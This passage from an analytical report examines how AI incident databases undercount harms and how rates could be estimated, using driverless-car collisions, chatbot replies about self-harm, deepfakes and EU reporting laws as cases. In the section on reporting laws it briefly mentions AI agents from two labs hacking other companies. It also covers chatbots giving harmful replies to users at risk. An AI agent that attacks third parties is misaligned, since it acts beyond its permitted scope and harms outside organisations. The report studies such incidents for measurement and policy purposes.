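- **O:** Three of the twelve AIID entries for 2025 described safety tests. The testers were not really seeking support, so a strict reading of O leaves nine.
- **R:** If R is a reported case of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in one individual, the 2025 count in AIID is six. If it is a bad response in any conversation, recorded or not, Mengesha and colleagues estimate about 4 million, mainly from company figures.
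- **T:** Allmendinger and colleagues found that a database's date for an incident was typically 117 days after the harm began. For a quarter of incidents the gap was at least 485 days, so choosing one date or the other always puts them in different years.

The method also tracks partial matches. A search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help may find few full matches but many cases involving adults or attempted suicides. Mengesha and colleagues treat having far more partial matches than full ones as a sign that the question is too narrow. That is useful advice, but an analyst who keeps widening the question until enough cases appear can end up with whatever trend they were looking for. Settling on the question before the search would prevent this.

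Their procedure also reports insufficient evidence if either period has fewer than three full matches. The self-harm search found only two in AIID for 2024, so it cannot establish a trend from AIID alone. They based their conclusion about the trend on other data.

A precise question helps by making the analyst's choices visible, but it cannot supply facts that the original news story left out, such as the user's age or the chatbot's reply.

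### Why equipment is easier to classify

HCRD has a fixed list of equipment types, and the operator who reports a leak can look at the equipment. Only eight of the 1,968 leaks that Bain selected had no equipment type. The categories have problems, since analysts must remember to halve the number of flange faces and some hole sizes are obviously wrong. But a flange from 1992 and one from 2015 belong in the same category, and someone can count how many flanges of each size are in service.

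AI has no obvious equivalent of a standard part such as a flange. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) observes that AI failures tend to be specific to one system and its setting, whereas older reporting systems typically deal with faulty parts that many machines share. AIID's closest equivalent is the "variant", a new incident that involves the same system as an earlier one and has similar causes and harms. Identifying a variant requires knowing that the system is the same, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

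Several groups have drawn up categories for AI incidents, some based on technical cause and others on harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that categories based on technology go out of date. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but revising the list makes new counts hard to compare with old ones. Categories based on harm should last longer, since a wrongful arrest is the same harm whatever software caused it. But they are less useful for predicting how often a particular system will fail.

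AIID hosts several of these schemes, on the reasonable view that they suit different questions. Calculating a failure frequency requires applying one scheme to every record, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has yet applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

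## How many AI incidents go unreported, and whether counts can be corrected

Even if someone applied one scheme to every record in AIID, the total would cover only reported incidents, which are an unknown share of all incidents. The expected count is the frequency multiplied by the reporting probability and the exposure, so a count alone cannot separate the frequency from the reporting probability.

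Suppose a database records 100 cases of some harm in a year from a product with 10 million users. If half of all cases reach the database, there were 200 cases, or 20 per million users, but if only one in a hundred does, there were 10,000, or 1,000 per million. The 100 records fit both rates equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More records of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the frequency multiplied by the reporting probability, but separating the two requires evidence from outside the database.

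### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, and make a record that survives. That record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If each filter let through 70% of the incidents that reached it, about 12% of all incidents would enter the database.

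The chance that an AI incident is reported varies widely. A fatal driverless-car crash under official investigation will almost certainly reach the news. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises applicants from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the problem.

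Both main databases depend on news reports. Most AIID contributors submit articles they happen to read, and 123 named people account for 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Some contributors use translation software to look for incidents in other languages, but both databases still over-represent dramatic events reported in English. Allmendinger and colleagues add that large companies from English-speaking countries get too much coverage.

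More specialised collections have a similar bias. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A single independent research site supplies its largest block of sources, and vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes appear in it more often. A company can look more dangerous than its competitors because it is more open about its failures.

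Private harms are the hardest to see. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots gave about 2.4 million bad replies to US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024. AIID has two matching entries for that year, or less than one per million bad replies. But both entries concern suicides, which are far more likely to reach the news than a bad reply that the user ignored. The probability that an event is reported is therefore tiny if every bad reply counts as an event, and much higher, though still unknown, if only deaths count.

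Other incidents are reported late. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found an average delay of 170 days between a driverless-car incident and its report in AIID. The most recent months therefore look safer than they were. Our World in Data warns, in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, that AIID's totals for past years continue to change.

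### Fear of lawsuits

Companies know about many failures that journalists never hear about, but they have a legal reason not to record them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that anyone suing for damages must show a harm, and that an internal list of AI incidents is a list of harms. A plaintiff's lawyers may be able to obtain that list through discovery. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Many companies do collect complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without being labeled harms.

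This argument is plausible, and Pasman and Rogers gave a similar explanation for the shortage of industrial failure data. But it rests on McGregor's experience working with companies and governments, and nobody has measured how many records are missing for this reason.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of the incidents themselves (1.7%). This low share is weak evidence that fear of lawsuits keeps companies from reporting incidents. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a misleading answer from one chatbot rarely matters to investors in a company as large as Alphabet, so the share would be low even without that fear.

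McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements, so that engineers can learn from failures without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would leave outsiders with even fewer incidents to count.

### The California test

Driverless cars are a rare case where AIID can be checked against a compulsory record. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared AIID's monthly driverless-car incidents with the collision reports for January 2019 to February 2025. AIID listed between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state's reports covered up to 22 collisions a month.

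They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. They did this separately for the two records and checked how often the phases matched.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation after shifting AIID by up to six months | 0.199 (two months) |
| Months assigned to the same phase | 15.3% |
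| Matches expected by chance | 9.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.062 |
| Points where the level shifted | 3 in AIID, 5 in the state's record, 2 in common |

A kappa of 0.062 means that the agreement was barely better than chance. Neither correlation was statistically significant, so late reporting cannot be the main reason for the mismatch. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although the stated dates span only 74. The error is unlikely to affect the conclusion.)

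AIID failed most clearly to track real incidents after Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, when one of them had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but AIID recorded slightly more driverless-car incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a surge in press coverage, though it was well within the range of chance. A regulator who watched only AIID would have had no sign that Cruise had suspended its cars.

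Small counts explain part of the poor result. Suppose that collisions average ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and that AIID records a random 6% of them. Even with this constant reporting probability, the expected correlation between recorded and actual monthly counts is only about 0.37, because the recorded count is usually between zero and two and varies mostly by chance. With 74 months of data, chance could also move the correlation by about 0.2 in either direction. The observed 0.123 is therefore lower than steady reporting would usually produce, but it is much closer to 0.37 than to 1.

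The phase comparison has a similar limitation. AIID listed no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules put every such month into a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The state recorded at least one collision every month, so the phases could not match in those 46 months. They matched in 13 of the other 39.

The two records also cover different events. AIID's driverless-car incidents include some outside California and some that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Dividing AIID's count by the state's would therefore not give a reporting probability. A better test would check whether AIID has an entry for each Californian collision. The share with an entry would be the reporting probability, and an analyst could calculate it separately for minor bumps and for collisions that caused injuries.

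The test is good evidence that monthly changes in AIID's counts are a poor guide to the number of collisions each month, even for a technology that journalists follow closely. It is weaker evidence about changes over several years, where the noise partly averages out. It also doesn't measure the reporting probability for other harms, although private harms are presumably less likely to be reported.

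Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the records. They show that a reader of the AIID reports can identify Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 without using the state's data. This is weak support for expert judgement, because the readers already knew the history of both companies.

### Adjusting for delay

Undercounting caused by late reporting is the easiest kind to correct, because analysts can measure past delays. If 20% of incidents normally reach a database by the end of the month in which they occur, an analyst multiplies the latest month's count by five. Abraham and colleagues used this method for deepfakes, where 97.7% of the incidents since 2021 entered the record within four months. They multiplied the counts for the last four months by up to five.

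The adjustment is reasonable but unstable, since one extra record in the latest month adds five incidents to the estimate. It also assumes that delays stay the same, but deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to appear. Most importantly, it predicts only how many incidents the database will eventually contain, so it leaves out incidents that are never reported, which have no delay to measure.

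### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method works for two lists of incidents:

estimated total = (number in A × number in B) ÷ number in both

Suppose database A has 60 incidents, database B has 50, and 30 appear in both. A contains 30 of B's 50 incidents, or 60%. If A also contains 60% of all incidents, there are 100 in total. The two databases hold 80 different incidents between them, so 20 would be missing from both.

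This calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an incident in A is no more likely than any other to be in B. It also assumes that every incident has some chance of appearing and that the analyst can recognise the same incident in both lists. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

| Situation | In A | In B | In both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
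| All assumptions hold | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| The databases use many of the same sources | 60 | 50 | 45 | 67 | 100 |
| Another 900 incidents never reach the news | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The analyst fails to match ten shared incidents | 60 | 50 | 20 | 150 | 100 |

The third situation is the most serious for AI. The two lists look the same as in the first row, so the analyst could not tell from the data that the estimate is ten times too low. Because AIID and AIM both rely mainly on news, capture-recapture would at best estimate how many incidents were newsworthy.

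Matching errors push the estimate up instead. Allmendinger and colleagues count doubtful matches as separate incidents in their pooled data, so the overlap would be too small and the estimated total too high.

Additional lists help if they come from different kinds of source. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a model to estimate the incidents that no reporting system recorded, based on which systems reported each known incident and how many people died in it. There seems to be no published estimate of this kind for AI. A promising attempt would combine news with insurance claims, hospital records or company complaints, since these might include harms that never make the news.

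### Multipliers and bounds

The simplest correction is a fixed multiplier. If a careful study found that AIID contains one in 20 cases of some harm, an analyst could multiply later counts by 20. This works only while the share stays at one in 20, and only for that harm, so a multiplier from driverless-car crashes couldn't be used to correct counts of bad medical advice.

California also shows why a multiplier fails over short periods. AIID had no incidents in more than half the months, so any multiplier would give an estimate of zero for them, but the state recorded collisions in every one of those months. The multiplier would work better over several years, because the empty months would average out with the busy ones.

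Giving a range is more honest. If an analyst has 12 records and is confident that the reporting probability is between 1% and 20%, the estimate is 60 to 1,200 events, ignoring chance variation. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest applying formal methods of this kind to incident databases, citing the economist Charles Manski's work on bounds for selectively sampled data. The method needs fewer assumptions because it doesn't pick a most likely value, but the analyst still has to justify the 1% and 20% limits.

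Mengesha and colleagues call the number of recorded incidents a hard lower bound on the number that occurred, but this is true only after an analyst has removed duplicates and unproven allegations.

Exposure, the number of opportunities for a harm, sets an upper bound on how often it occurs. For individual cases of chatbots giving bad replies about self-harm in 2025, AIID gives a lower bound of six. Mengesha and colleagues estimate about 12 million relevant conversations, so the upper bound is two million times the lower one. They sensibly give no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. For many AI harms, public incident records alone will not narrow the range that far.

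### Whether trends survive

Mengesha and colleagues compare trends instead of levels because a constant reporting probability cancels out of the ratio between two years' counts:

ratio of counts = ratio of frequencies × ratio of reporting probabilities × ratio of exposures

If the reporting probability instead rises from 3% to 6%, the count doubles even if incidents are no more frequent. There is good reason to expect such changes in the reporting of AI incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists media attention, regulation, product adoption and researchers' tools as factors that change over time, and it declines to estimate how common incidents are from its own counts.

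Abraham and colleagues tried to measure how attention affects deepfake reports, using Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for attention. When searches were one standard deviation higher, AIID recorded 88% more incidents, after adjusting for time and the availability of deepfake software. That would be a large bias, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), and the data were consistent with anything from a 15% decrease to a fourfold increase. A wave of real incidents would also lead more people to search for the word, so the correlation cannot show whether recorded incidents rose because of greater attention or because more incidents occurred.

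The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* instead tracks how shares of coverage shift among 14 themes. Shares are less sensitive to a general increase in AI news, but if coverage of deepfakes doubles, the share for privacy incidents falls even when just as many occur.

A new reporting law would distort trends even more than a change in attention. If a law raised the reporting probability from 5% to 50%, the count would increase tenfold in the law's first year. The apparent rise in offshore leaks between 1995 and 2003 may have had a similar cause.

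Some trends are too large to be explained by changes in reporting alone. Suppose a count rises from 100 to 300 with no change in exposure, and the probability that an incident is reported could have changed by up to a factor of two in either direction. The frequency then rose by a factor of between 1.5 and 6, so an analyst can say the harm became more frequent, but not by how much. If the count rose only from 100 to 150, the frequency could have fallen by as much as a quarter or risen to as much as triple. Analysts who publish AI trends should state how much they think reporting could have changed, so that readers can check whether the trend is larger than that.

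### Legal duties to report

A legal duty to report could make the reporting probability higher and steadier. By May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring AI-specific incident reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
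| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | In practice, probably from December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | From January 2027 |

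Under the AI Act, a serious incident is, broadly, one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

Reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. The Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

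The start date for reporting on high-risk systems is less clear because of an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. The reporting duty is in Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, so the delay may not formally apply to it. But the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so few companies are likely to have a duty to report until those rules apply.

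The amendment also centralises some of the reporting. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Its new powers include receiving serious incident reports. This should make incidents easier to count, because national authorities would otherwise each hold part of the record.

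An early case shows that the reporting threshold is still uncertain. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such cases. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that OpenAI had to report the incident, which affected the AI platform Hugging Face, but that similar incidents in future might fall outside the Act. Given this disagreement, companies will probably interpret the duty to report differently from one another, as offshore operators did when their reporting criteria were vague.

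None of these laws is likely to produce a usable rate soon. According to Mengesha and colleagues, none of them requires anyone to publish the incident reports. The American laws also cover events so severe that a year with no reports would be normal, and a count of zero or one provides little information about frequency. The EU's threshold is lower and could eventually produce larger counts, but calculating a rate would still require a matching measure of how much the AI systems were used.

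The US Congress is considering a broader approach in H.R. 9333, a bill from June 2026. According to McGregor, it would define terms ranging from "vulnerability" to "catastrophe" and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, where companies are used to sharing information and have less to fear from lawsuits. This is politically realistic, but it would leave out most of the harms in AIID. Voluntary reporting has also produced poor statistics in American healthcare, where CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) found that it led to missing incidents and data that analysts could not compare. CSET recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports.

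Regulators could make compulsory reports much more useful by checking for missing ones. For example, an inspector might review a random sample of a company's flagged cases and find 50 that met the legal threshold, of which the company had reported 40. The estimated reporting probability would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the regulator could correct the reported count by dividing it by 0.8. The sample would miss any incident the company never flagged, so the true probability could be lower. To turn the corrected count into a frequency, the regulator would also have to collect exposure data from the same company, as California does with driverless cars.

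## Finding a denominator for AI harm

A count of incidents can double while the technology gets safer. Companies filed 537 reports of US crashes involving driverless cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Over the same two years, Mengesha and colleagues estimate, the cars' annual mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million. Reports per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.5:

change in rate = change in count ÷ change in exposure = 1.9 ÷ 3.3 = 0.58

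According to Santoro's *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026), driverless cars are the one field where both the numerator and the denominator of a harm rate are readily available. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers do not have to disclose its role and vendors do not report volumes. The number of companies using the software is no substitute for the number of decisions, because it can grow very little while the number of automated rejections can keep rising.

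### Choosing a unit

Industrial tables give vessel failures per year but hose failures per hour of use, since an idle hose is unlikely to burst. With a good unit, doubling the exposure roughly doubles the expected number of events if nothing else changes. Each candidate unit for AI therefore involves an assumption about how harm arises.

| Unit | Assumption | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Every user runs the same risk | Existing users start using the system more |
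| Conversations | Every conversation carries the same risk | Long conversations are more dangerous |
| Tokens (the word fragments a model processes) | Risk grows with the amount of text | A new model writes more text per answer |
| Decisions | Each decision is a separate chance of error | One faulty rule spoils thousands of decisions |
| Agent-hours | An agent does harm at a steady rate while it runs | Agents get faster and do more per hour |
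| Deployed systems | Harm comes from having the system at all | Some systems get far more use than others |
| Company-years | Harm depends on how a company manages its AI | Companies differ greatly in size |

The choice of denominator can change the rate a lot. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The share of users would also be higher over a month than over a week, because more people would have at least one conversation with such signs.

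Messages are a poor unit for this kind of harm. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, so a thousand messages in one conversation may be riskier than a thousand separate questions. Some warning signs also appear only across many messages. If users start having longer conversations, harm per message could rise even if the model doesn't change.

Tokens have a different problem, because the rate of harm per token can fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose a new model writes ten times as many tokens per answer as the old one, but makes as many harmful mistakes per answer. Its rate per token is 90% lower. This is a realistic concern, because Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that "reasoning" models can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a slightly better answer.

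Agent-hours bias the rate in the other direction. If an agent works twice as fast and makes the same number of mistakes per task, its mistakes per hour double. Counting tasks would fix this, but Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so an average task may soon give an agent many more chances to do damage.

Police use of face recognition illustrates the trouble with counting deployed systems. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 25% of US jurisdictions used it in 2023 and 27% in 2024. Over the same period, police searches on one commercial service reportedly doubled. If wrongful arrests had also doubled, the rate per jurisdiction using face recognition would have risen by about 85%, while the rate per search on that service would have stayed the same.

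Company-years make the most sense for events such as the theft of a model, where a company's security probably matters more than how many people chat with its product. But tracking five developers for ten years would yield only 50 company-years, covering many different models and security arrangements.

When several units are plausible, an analyst can calculate the rate for each. A fall in the rates per user, per conversation and per token is much better evidence of improvement than a fall only in the rate for the fastest-growing unit.

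### Three denominators in one hospital

Santoro compares three possible units for AI in healthcare:

- **Model output:** every prediction, risk score or warning, even if no clinician sees it.
- **AI-assisted decision:** every case where the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds.
- **Patient encounter:** every visit or stay during which an AI system is active.

Suppose a hospital records 20 adverse outcomes in a year among patients whose care involved AI. This number and the others in the table are invented.

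| Unit | Number in the year | Adverse outcomes per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 0.1 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 4 |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 20 |

If the hospital then installs a background tool that doubles the number of outputs and changes nothing else, the rate per output halves, while the other two rates correctly stay the same.

Encounters are the easiest to count from existing data, but counting them gives a visit where AI sorted the paperwork the same weight as one where it suggested the diagnosis. Decisions are more closely tied to the harm. Most electronic health records do not flag them, although Santoro thinks better logging could solve that. Even then, a count of decisions would leave out cases where a system should have raised an alarm but did not, because the clinician had no recommendation to respond to.

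None of the three rates shows whether AI caused the outcomes. Very sick patients have more adverse outcomes and may also have more AI-assisted decisions. Santoro therefore separates counting outcomes from establishing their cause, which requires a comparison with similar patients treated without AI. Santoro also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a low average rate can hide a high rate in one group.

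### The self-harm estimate

Mengesha and colleagues chose conversations as the unit for chatbots and self-harm. Nobody publishes the number of conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so the team built it up in steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in missing months by interpolation.
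2. They scaled this up to all chatbots using OpenAI's share of web traffic, then kept the 18% of users in the US. The result rises from about 34 million weekly users to 243 million.
3. They multiplied by 0.15%, which is OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For January 2024 this gives about 51,000 conversations a week.
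4. They multiplied each month's conversations by an assumed share of bad replies: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Bad replies per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Bad replies rose by two-thirds, while the rate fell by 44%. (The paper gives the last ratio as 3/1.7 = 0.55. The fraction is upside down, but the answer is about right.)

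The fall in the rate largely reflects the team's assumptions. The team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by an assumed share, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share. The 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed 60%. The 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted towards the later months because use was growing. If use had been level throughout 2025, the rate would have been 0.40. The user numbers determine how many bad replies there were, but the trend in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's account of its own models.

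Annual totals also hide what happened within 2025. The table applies the team's assumptions to individual months, using an interpolated number of users for July.

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weekly users | 34 million | about 165 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations in the month | 220,000 | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Assumed share of bad replies | 60% | 60% | 8% |
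| Conversations with a bad reply | 130,000 | 650,000 | 130,000 |

On these assumptions, bad replies peaked in the summer of 2025 and by December had returned to their level of two years earlier, even though there were seven times as many relevant conversations. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that absolute harm is increasing, which is true of the two annual totals but not of the last few months. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

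### Testing the assumptions

The boldest assumption is that OpenAI's figures apply to every chatbot. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the assumption covers more and more conversations for which there is no data. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, by May 2026. Even if the other chatbots had kept giving bad replies 60% of the time, the combined rate would still have fallen from 60% to about 43%. This calculation assumes that ChatGPT had about 65% of the conversations in 2025 and that OpenAI's own figures are right.

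The assumed 60% is less certain. OpenAI published some of its results only as graphs or relative changes, and none for models before GPT-4o. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that bad replies fell by 65–80% across several sensitive topics, whereas a drop from 60% to 8% is a fall of 87%. The baselines may differ, but an 80% reduction that ended at 8% would have started at 40%. With a 40% start, the rate falls from 0.40 to about 0.25, and there were 1.6 million bad replies in 2024 instead of 2.4 million.

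The later shares have less effect on the result. The Decoder reports that the share of acceptable replies about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, close to the 80% and 92% that the team used. Using The Decoder's figures instead changes the 2025 rate by only about 0.01.

Other assumptions affect the level more than the trend. OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, and the team applied the results to all relevant ones, which probably makes the estimated number of bad replies too high. A user with five such conversations in a week counts once, while a conversation that continues for three weeks counts three times. The 0.15% comes from October 2025, and the calculation assumes the same figure for early 2024, when ChatGPT had a much smaller and perhaps different group of users.

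The calculation also gives everyone's conversations equal weight. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, often after thousands of messages, and companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with that age group. The average rate could fall while the rate for teenagers on those apps rose. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and companion apps separately.

To express their confidence, they gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. Each exposure estimate got a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from these ranges and classified the results:

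| Classification | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | Use is rising and harm per use is falling | 58.6% |
| Unclassifiable | At least one trend is too uncertain | 31.6% |
| Escalating | Harm per use is rising and use is not falling | 9.8% |

On the same inputs that give the 58.6%, the probability that the rate fell by more than about 5% is 82%. The method then deliberately moves weight to "unclassifiable" because some draws point the other way, so the 58.6% is not the probability that the rate fell.

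The uncertainty factors are rough guesses. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the team calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would change both by the same proportion and leave the rate unchanged. The main risk is an error in the assumed shares, and there is no good way to quantify it without data from other companies.

### GitHub stars as a proxy for deepfakes

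For deepfakes, the obvious measure of exposure would be the number of fakes made or of attempts to deceive someone, but nobody can count either. Abraham and colleagues instead used the popularity of deepfake software. They added up the stars given to eight leading tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can bookmark a project by starring it. They halved each star's weight every 24 months because old tools fall out of use.

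This is a weak proxy. A star means a programmer found a project interesting. A fraudster may use a commercial app that has no stars, and one person with one tool can make a single video or ten thousand.

The team's model of Google searches and deepfake reports used the star index to measure software availability and also included a trend over time. The team then looked for lasting changes in how far AIID's actual monthly counts were above or below the model's predictions. Their main analysis found that the counts shifted from low to high relative to the predictions in March 2022 and stayed high until the data ended 43 months later. The raw counts did not surge until 2023.

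The shift from low to high also appeared when the analysis was repeated with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, but its date varied. It came in February 2022 with the two shorter half-lives and in September 2021 with the 24-month one, six months earlier than in the main analysis with the same half-life. The evidence therefore supports a lasting rise in recorded incidents relative to the model, beginning around the turn of 2022, but the date is too uncertain to link the rise to events in a particular month. Every version used the same star data, so the test cannot show whether stars track the number of deepfakes.

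A finer division of the data shows that AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month from February to September 2025, about double the 6.7 of the previous two years. Yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average, and under their rules Abraham and colleagues classified the period as "rare and mitigated". They explain that the number of stars, the denominator, had grown substantially, and they leave open whether the risk really fell or the denominator just grew faster than the number of incidents.

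The model's time trend is another reason for doubt. It allows incidents per star to accelerate over the years. A score near the average therefore means only that incidents matched a rising prediction, and incidents per star could still have been well above their earlier level.

### Comparing an incident index with a usage index

Trout and colleagues, who write about insuring AI agents, wanted a measure like deaths per vehicle-mile for the most advanced AI systems. No single pair of public statistics provides one, so they built two indices, each set to 1 in 2023.

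The incident index averages four series: generative AI incidents in AIID, lawsuits, OpenAI's content reports and moderation actions, and a similar series from Anthropic that includes banned accounts. The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on model access, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to 19.6% of its 2023 value.

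| Comparison | Ratio in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Full indices (2023 = 100%) | 19.6% |
| Full indices with any one series removed | 11.2–30.9% |
| AIID incidents ÷ business spending (2023 = 100%) | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits ÷ business spending (2023 = 100%) | 12.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions ÷ ChatGPT messages (2024 = 100%) | 87.5% |

The team recalculated the ratio after removing each series and each pair of series, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both AIID and the lawsuits and relied on company disclosures alone. In that version the ratio rose sharply, at least partly because data for 2023 were missing.

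The result holds when any one series is removed, but it could still be wrong about safety because this check cannot expose an error that the remaining series share. AIID depends on journalists and a few editors, and lawsuits depend on lawyers and courts. None of these can easily grow 19-fold in two years, so both series would lag behind usage even if each use were as risky as before. If the reporting probability fell to a fifth of its 2023 level, that alone would account for the entire drop. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention.

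The last row of the table is the only comparison in which both numbers come from the same company, and it shows far less improvement than the full index. OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold in a year and messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell 12.5%. The full index fell by an average of about 56% a year. Moderation actions are also an imperfect measure of harm, since they include harm that OpenAI prevented and increase when the company gets better at finding violations.

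Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional but not definitive. They have only three annual data points, and the ratio does not measure how large the risk is, so an insurer could not use it to set a premium.

### Why a forecast of incidents is not a forecast of risk

AIID's yearly totals depend on reporting and use as well as on how dangerous AI systems are, so a growth curve fitted to them can't by itself forecast the danger in 2030. If the curve projected eight times as many incidents in 2030 as in 2025, some or all of the increase could come from more reporting or wider use.

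| Growth in use | Reporting probability | Frequency of harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Unchanged | Doubles |
| 8-fold | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 20-fold | Unchanged | Falls by 60% |
| 20-fold | Halves | Falls by 20% |

Checking the curve against past years doesn't solve this, because that only tests how well the curve predicts the database. Similarly, the forecast's margin of error may cover the likely range of AIID's total, but it leaves out the uncertainty about how many incidents journalists miss and how much people will use AI. A count forecast is still useful for some purposes, such as deciding how many editors AIID will need.

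Projecting from a growth curve also means assuming that the causes of past growth will continue. Under Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions, monthly bad replies about self-harm rose fivefold between January 2024 and July 2025. At that pace, there would have been about a million in December. The same assumptions put the December figure at about 130,000, because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

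## What can be inferred from few events or none

Even with a clear definition, complete reporting and a well-measured exposure, a count depends partly on chance. Two platforms with the same leak rate will often have different numbers of leaks in a year. Statisticians usually describe this variation with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of k events when the expected number is μ:

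P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

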